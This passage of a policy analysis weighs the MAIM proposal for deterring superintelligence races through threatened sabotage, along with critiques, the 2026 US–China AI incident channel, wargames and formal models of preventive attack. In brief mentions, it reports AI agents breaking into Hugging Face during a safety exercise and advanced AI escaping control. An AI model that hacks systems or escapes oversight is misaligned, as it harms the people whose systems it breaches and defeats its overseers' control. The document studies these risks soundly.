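Carrying out the threat could start a war between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would ignore the threat.

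Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is an aggressive act, which a rival could treat as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues call the sabotage threat "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence. Most people do not yet see a large training run as an aggressive act, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments realise what is at stake. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

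Attitudes could change, but the attacker needs its victim to accept the new view, and the victim has strong reasons not to. The United States would be unlikely to agree that its companies had committed an act of war by training a model, and existing law would largely support its position.

The power grid example also weakens the reply, because if fear of a nuclear response has kept rivals from attacking the American grid, the same fear should discourage them from disabling the power station that supplies an American AI project. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat because it carries less risk of war, but it is also likely to cause shorter delays.

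Rehman and colleagues identified another problem, which Mazarr restates. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could probably prevent any attack, so rivals would want to act early, when they had the least evidence. The RAND researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoid intensity.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame this on the race for superintelligence and say that communication and inspections would make it less dangerous. Mazarr's account of current thinking is evidence against the first claim. He says American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect gradual competition and see no moment of great danger approaching. If so, neither government is close to attacking, and making MAIM official policy might cause the suspicion that the proposal is meant to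 control. Even without it, a sudden acceleration in AI progress could frighten governments.

### Whether threats would drive projects into secrecy

A country that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its work. Arnold thinks both sides would tighten their secrecy and step up counterespionage, and might spread false information to make their progress look slower than it is. Spies sent to check for dangerous projects could also steal the research. Neither side would know whether the other's spies had come to monitor or to steal, so the spying that MAIM relies on could cause a crisis.

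Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a hidden and heavily protected race would be dangerous, and present MAIM as the way to avoid it. They want states to keep their projects visible and vulnerable to one another. They think a state that hid its project and refused inspections would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions.

Hiding a project is weak evidence of hostility, however. Neither Yandex nor the United Arab Emirates was trying to dominate the world, but Yandex stopped disclosing the location of its supercomputers after Ukrainian drones hit its data centres, and the Emirates considered splitting up its Stargate campus after Iran threatened it. A government that wanted only to protect ordinary AI services would take many of the same precautions as one that was secretly building superintelligence, so rivals could easily mistake one for the other.

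If inspections protected a country from attack, the threat of sabotage might lead its government to let inspectors in to prove that it had nothing dangerous. But a list of its most important data centres would also be a list of targets, so secrecy would look safer unless the government trusted its rival not to misuse the information.

### How far MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence

In both nuclear deterrence and the proposed AI deterrence, rivals restrain each other because each can do the other great harm and neither can fully protect itself. Both depend on leaders who weigh the consequences, and both can use communication to reduce the risk of accidents. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and compare them with the situation in AI.

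| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line for action | A nuclear launch | No agreed level of AI progress |
| A visible threat | Missiles in flight | Development may be hidden or hard to interpret |
| A known attacker | Usually clear | AI attacks may be hard to trace |
| Ability to respond survives an attack | Very likely | Unclear |
| The response works | Very likely | The rival may rebuild or move its training |
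| The weapon stays under control | Warheads do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison unfair. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous. A state relying on MAIM therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or identify its attacker. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though events have often strained its assumptions, and that MAIM needs to work for only some years.

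This answers the points in the third and fourth rows of the table. It makes those in the first two rows more important, because a state that acts beforehand must forecast what its rival will be able to do, while a government under nuclear attack has far less to guess about.

The difference in timing also makes waiting riskier under MAIM. A country with well-protected nuclear missiles can wait to see whether a warning is false, because enough of its missiles will survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, a country that waits too long may lose the ability to stop its rival. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it depends on the threat to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War rested on each side knowing that it would gain nothing by doing so.

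Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer than the one with MAD, but less encouraging, because attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results and none of those that caused a delay hit a country that already had nuclear weapons.

### RAND's alternatives

Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, has since co-written a different strategy, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It starts from the same worry as MAIM, that states will race because they expect the first to succeed to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to "ride out" the transition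 to AGI, whatever course that takes.

The strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI infrastructure more resilient, so that an attack would disrupt it less and a rival would have less reason to try one. It would also develop defences against the new weapons and methods that AI might give its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller's priority is to avoid disaster and leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

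Mazarr proposes a similar approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather more intelligence about foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society against terrorists, criminals and AI systems that escape control. It would also hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure and keep spare capacity. Mazarr does not expect promises alone to overcome the distrust between the two countries.

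His argument depends on progress being gradual and uneven. He thinks AI will improve faster in some fields than in others, and that discoveries will take years to turn into products and weapons. A country that fell behind in one field would then have time to catch up, so it would have little reason to start a war. If an intelligence recursion gave one side a huge lead within months, protecting the other side's data centres would help it much less. Defences against AI-enabled weapons might still help, but their designers would have to anticipate weapons that nobody had yet invented.

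This disagreement about speed matters more than any detail of either plan. If progress is gradual, MAIM is an unnecessary risk. If it is sudden, resilience may not protect a country that has fallen behind, and sabotage may also come too late. MAIM works best when progress is fast enough to frighten governments but slow enough for them to notice and respond.

Resilience could also make it harder for each country to know what its rivals are doing. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding some of its own. If China did the same, each government would know less about the other and might fear the worst. A country could avoid some of this problem by protecting its data centres without concealing them, for example by keeping spare servers, transformers and copies of its models at other sites. Its rivals could see that it was preparing to survive an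 attack, though they couldn't rule out that it was also preparing to race ahead.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same terms, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The American version says "super intelligence" where the Chinese version says "AI", but that is Trump's preferred name for AI and does not mean the talks are limited to systems more capable than humans.

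On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the US and China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents.

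A week later, neither government had said publicly which incidents would count as serious, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents at home. He said they would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably appoint technical staff.

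Triolo thinks an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country might trigger an alert. This was a realistic concern by the time of the summit, because nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should be reported quickly to both leaders.

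The channel could help with one of the critics' concerns. If an American company's agents accidentally damaged a Chinese data centre, China might mistake the damage for covert sabotage and retaliate. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. Beijing might not, because a government that had ordered the sabotage would also have reason to call it an accident.

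So far it does little to address the other objections. A rival can learn from an alert that something has gone wrong, but not how close a country is to superintelligence. A successful intelligence recursion might involve no incident. Neither country has announced inspections, limits on automated research or a promise not to attack the other's AI projects. They have yet to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents, and crossing it would not justify sabotage.

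The planned exchange on testing methods might eventually help the two governments develop shared measures of dangerous capabilities, which any agreed limit would need. But Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the September summit's modest results might be close to the most the two countries' relations allow.

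The agreement is also relevant to the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that deterrence is a realistic route to cooperation. The United States and China agreed to talk and exchange warnings without either publicly threatening to sabotage the other's AI. But they have not agreed to inspections, which Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be slow to accept unless something forces them to.

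## Exercises and formal models in which rivals can attack each other's AI projects

There is no public evidence that the United States or China has bombed or sabotaged the other's AI projects. Researchers have therefore studied the possibility with role-playing exercises and mathematical models. In one exercise, people who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage gave more aggressive advice. In the models, a state that fears falling behind can have good reason to attack, but only if the attack delays its rival for long enough. It has less reason to attack if other competitors would also benefit from the delay.

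### Exercises with human players

RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study when competitors in an AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game also examines how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND calls its results initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. Such results can suggest reasons for an attack that analysts had overlooked, but they can't show how likely a real government is to attack, because players don't suffer the consequences of starting a war.

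An earlier RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), has more detailed results. In each of its six runs, participants advised the American president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

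Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that helped American AI but made a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

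The exercise doesn't show that belief in a first-mover advantage causes aggression, because people who already distrust China may be quicker both to believe in such an advantage and to recommend tough measures. An aggressive response also need not mean an attack, since many of the proposals concerned investment, energy rules and access to government data. Everyone advised the American side, so the exercise gives little evidence of how Chinese leaders would react. Its most useful finding may be that participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true before they could decide what to do, as a real president would have to do with less time for discussion.

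RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes another series of seven two-hour games, in which a fictional Chinese campaign exploited American anger about AI and job losses, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. The scenario's designers decided that China would attack, so the games can't show whether it would. But they do suggest that an attacker who mixed sabotage with genuine protests could expect retaliation to come late or fall on the wrong people.

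The longest-running exercise of this kind is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Cyber operations were widespread, mostly for espionage, and teams found it hard to cooperate. Often more than one team won. If that happened in reality, falling slightly behind would be less disastrous than many participants in Two Moonshots feared, and rivals would have less reason to attack. But these patterns come from the organisers' memories, and the rules they wrote influenced the results.

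A session in Paris shows how much a game's rules can affect its outcome. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* reports that the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and that the moderator then raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator's reasoning resembles McKinney's argument that China has less to lose in a war if it is already cut off from Taiwanese chips. That argument may be right, but the game only illustrates it, because the Chinese team had not decided to invade.

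### Why a declining state might attack

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a peaceful settlement that both would prefer. But a state growing stronger can't bind itself to honour a settlement once it has the power to demand more. Its rival knows this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. This can happen even when both sides are rational and well informed.

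Suppose a declining state expects to lose 40 units of something it values, such as security or influence, once its rival has a much better AI. An attack has a 40 per cent chance of averting that loss, but the state expects to lose 10 units by attacking, including losses from retaliation. The attack reduces the expected loss from the rival's AI by 0.4 × 40 = 16 units, so the state expects to gain 6 units overall.

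Both states could be better off if the rising state gave up 10 units to prevent an attack. The declining state would accept any deal that reduced its loss by more than 6 units. If the rising state gains whatever its rival loses, the rising state would lose 16 units on average from an attack, plus the damage. But it would have to give up the 10 units later, when it was strong enough to refuse.

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same difficulty explains several other causes of war, and that it depends on how far and how fast power shifts. If the rising state can hand over enough before it becomes strong, its rival doesn't have to trust its promises. A shipment of accelerators would be such a concession, because the seller can't easily take the chips back, but the rival would still have to trust a promise to share a future model. The rising state can keep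 making small concessions if power shifts gradually, but a sudden leap in AI might leave no time for them.

In this theory a war usually settles the matter, at least for a long time, whereas an attack on an AI project may only postpone it. The condition for attacking is therefore better written as

*q* × *L* × *d* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the attack works, *L* is the loss it would avert, *d* is the fraction of the period at stake that the delay covers, and *c* is the cost to the attacker. If the delay covers only a quarter of the period, the attack in the example is worth 4 units and costs 10. The delay would have to cover at least 62.5 per cent of the period to make it worthwhile. Attacking again each time the rival recovered wouldn't help, because four such attacks would cost 40 units and be worth 16.

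The formula treats every part of the period as equally important, which may be wrong. A quarter of the period could be worth nearly all of *L* if the attacker used it to finish its own project and then stayed ahead, or almost nothing if the rival caught up as soon as repairs were complete. Governments considering an attack would have to estimate how much the delay would be worth. The wide disagreement over how far the 2025 strikes had delayed Iran suggests that their estimates would be poor, even after the attack.

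Fearon himself doubts that *L* would be as large as many people fear. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by experts on AI and security, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect their controls from outside networks. A country that lost the AI race could therefore still deter an invasion.

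However, leaders may not believe this. Karl Mueller, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, points out in the same collection that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than what it can really do. In the example, suppose the true loss is only 20 units, because nuclear weapons would still protect the declining state. Even an attack whose effects lasted the whole period would then be worth 8 units, less than its cost, but a leader who believed the loss was 40 units would still attack.

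The other contributors disagree about what would correct such mistakes. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competitors neglect safety and security to keep up. Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed, and it is unclear why governments racing each other would become more open, since competition is a common reason for AI companies to publish less.

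Mueller also describes three ways to prevent an attack, and each changes a different part of the calculation:

- A country can protect, hide or duplicate its AI facilities, which lowers the attacker's chance of success, *q*, and shortens the delay, *d*.
- It can threaten retaliation, which raises the cost, *c*, though less so for covert sabotage.
- It can offer transparency or shared technology, which reduces the loss, *L*, that its rival expects.

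Sharing technology comes closest to solving the problem that Fearon identified, provided the country shares it before pulling ahead. Promises to restrict AI are harder to make believable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets to check a promise. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That would help a rival see whether a data centre was serving an army, but it would not help much if the rival feared a civilian research project.

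### Sabotage when other competitors share the gain

The examples so far have only two states. The economist Kai Konrad studied contests with more rivals in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000), a theoretical paper about groups that lobby for the same prize. Each group can spend effort on its own campaign or on damaging a competitor's. Damaging one competitor improves the saboteur's chances, but the other groups also benefit, without any effort of their own. Konrad concluded that sabotage is mainly a problem in contests with few competitors.

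A simple version of the argument assumes that each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose all competitors make the same effort and one eliminates another.

| Competitors | Attacker's chance before | Attacker's chance after | Attacker's gain | Combined gain of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50 points | none |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 17 points | 17 points |
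| 4 | 25% | 33% | 8 points | 17 points |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 15 points |

If the prize is worth 100 units and an attack costs 10, attacking is worthwhile with two or three competitors but not with four. Each competitor may also wait for another to attack. Effort is fixed in this version, whereas competitors in Konrad's model choose how hard to try, but the gain is shared for the same reason in both.

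Competitors in AI are far from equal. Suppose, very crudely, that a country's chance of reaching AGI first equals its share of computing power in the 2025 sample of large AI systems. Those shares were about 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 10 for everyone else. If China destroyed half of America's compute, its own chance would rise from 15 to 24 per cent, and the other countries' combined chance from 10 to 16 per cent. China would get three-fifths of the benefit but bear all the retaliation. If the United States destroyed half of China's compute, it would gain 6 percentage points and the other countries less than one. By Konrad's argument, China therefore has more reason for restraint than the United States, especially since some of the countries that would benefit are American allies.

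The argument applies more strongly within each country. A Chinese operation that ruined one American company's training run would mostly help that company's American competitors, who might also hire its staff.

### An experiment on sabotage in tournaments

People don't always behave as contest theory predicts, so economists have also tested sabotage in laboratories. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm paid students $1 for each envelope they addressed and filled. In the tournament version, the most productive student also won a $25 bonus. In some sessions the students assessed one another's work and could sabotage a competitor by reporting less output or worse quality than they had seen.

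The tournament made students work harder only when they could not sabotage each other. When sabotage was possible, they sabotaged each other more than students who were not competing for a bonus. They also put in less effort, because they expected others to undervalue their work.

This gives some support to the idea that fear of sabotage can discourage a competitor from racing. But a student who expected unfair treatment could only work less or put up with it, while a government can guard its data centres, hide them or strike back. Sabotage also cost the students nothing, and they could mark down several competitors in one session, so the experiment is closer to cheap cyberattacks than to missile strikes. The sums were small, and nobody's safety depended on who won.

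### Models of the race to AGI

RAND has published two game-theory models of the race, one without attacks and one with them. In the first, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two identical countries with the same information choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risks. This is their only choice, so neither can attack the other. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, but the other still gains something because it can adopt the technology later.

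The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Coming first is worth 100 units and coming second 40. A country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance of coming first, and otherwise the chances are equal. If the AGI comes from an accelerated programme, its risks cost both countries 20 units. One country's average result is then:

| Its own choice | Other country chooses baseline | Other country accelerates |
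|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 36 |
| Accelerated | 72 | 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up with 50 when they could have had 70. If the risks subtracted 40 units instead of 20, a country that accelerated alone would get 56, less than the 70 it would get by staying at baseline. Neither would then want to break an agreement to go slowly, though each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Abraham and colleagues reach the same general result, that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

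Attacks would be easy to add. In the illustration, an attack that raised a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent would be worth 12 units, a fifth of the difference between first and second place. If coming second were worth 60 units instead of 40, the same attack would be worth only 8. The temptation to attack depends on how much worse it is to come second. Even a very valuable technology might give rivals little reason to fight if it spreads quickly.

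The second model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), includes sabotage as a choice. The United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible when the model includes the growing danger of accidents, misuse and loss of control.

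The result for repeated rounds is notable because repetition often helps players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate. Each player can punish the other for cheating in the previous round, so a cheater gains less. This works only if both expect the game to continue, and a country that expects AGI to settle the contest for good has less reason to care about later rounds.

Root's model shows that mutual sabotage can follow from rational choices, but not that sabotage would be worthwhile in reality, because the result depends on the values he assigns to each outcome. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if sabotage is the better choice whatever the rival does. If sabotage delayed the rival by only a few weeks and carried a serious risk of retaliation, it would no longer be one. The model also has only two players, so it leaves out the other competitors who would share the gain from sabotage in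 Konrad's model.

In Clancy and Naugle's AI rivalry model, each country tries to increase its own inputs to AI and can degrade its rival's. The model's diagram shows how accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers combine to produce AI capability, which is measured mainly by total computing power. Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that states may use diplomatic, economic and military means to control access to it. Because the possibility of attack is built into the model, it can't be used as evidence that attacks will happen.

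The diagram is more helpful for thinking about what an attacker should hit. Some inputs take longer to expand than others, so a country with plenty of chips may still lack electricity. Suppose its chips need two gigawatts to run but it has only one. If an attack destroyed a third of the chips, the country would still have more than it could run, but losing a third of its power supply would cut its working compute by a third. The attacker would need to know which input was scarcest at the time.

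Clancy and Naugle leave improvements in chip-making and more efficient training methods out of the model, though these are two of the main ways Chinese developers have coped with American export controls. A simulation built on the current diagram would therefore probably exaggerate how long an attack could hold a rival back.
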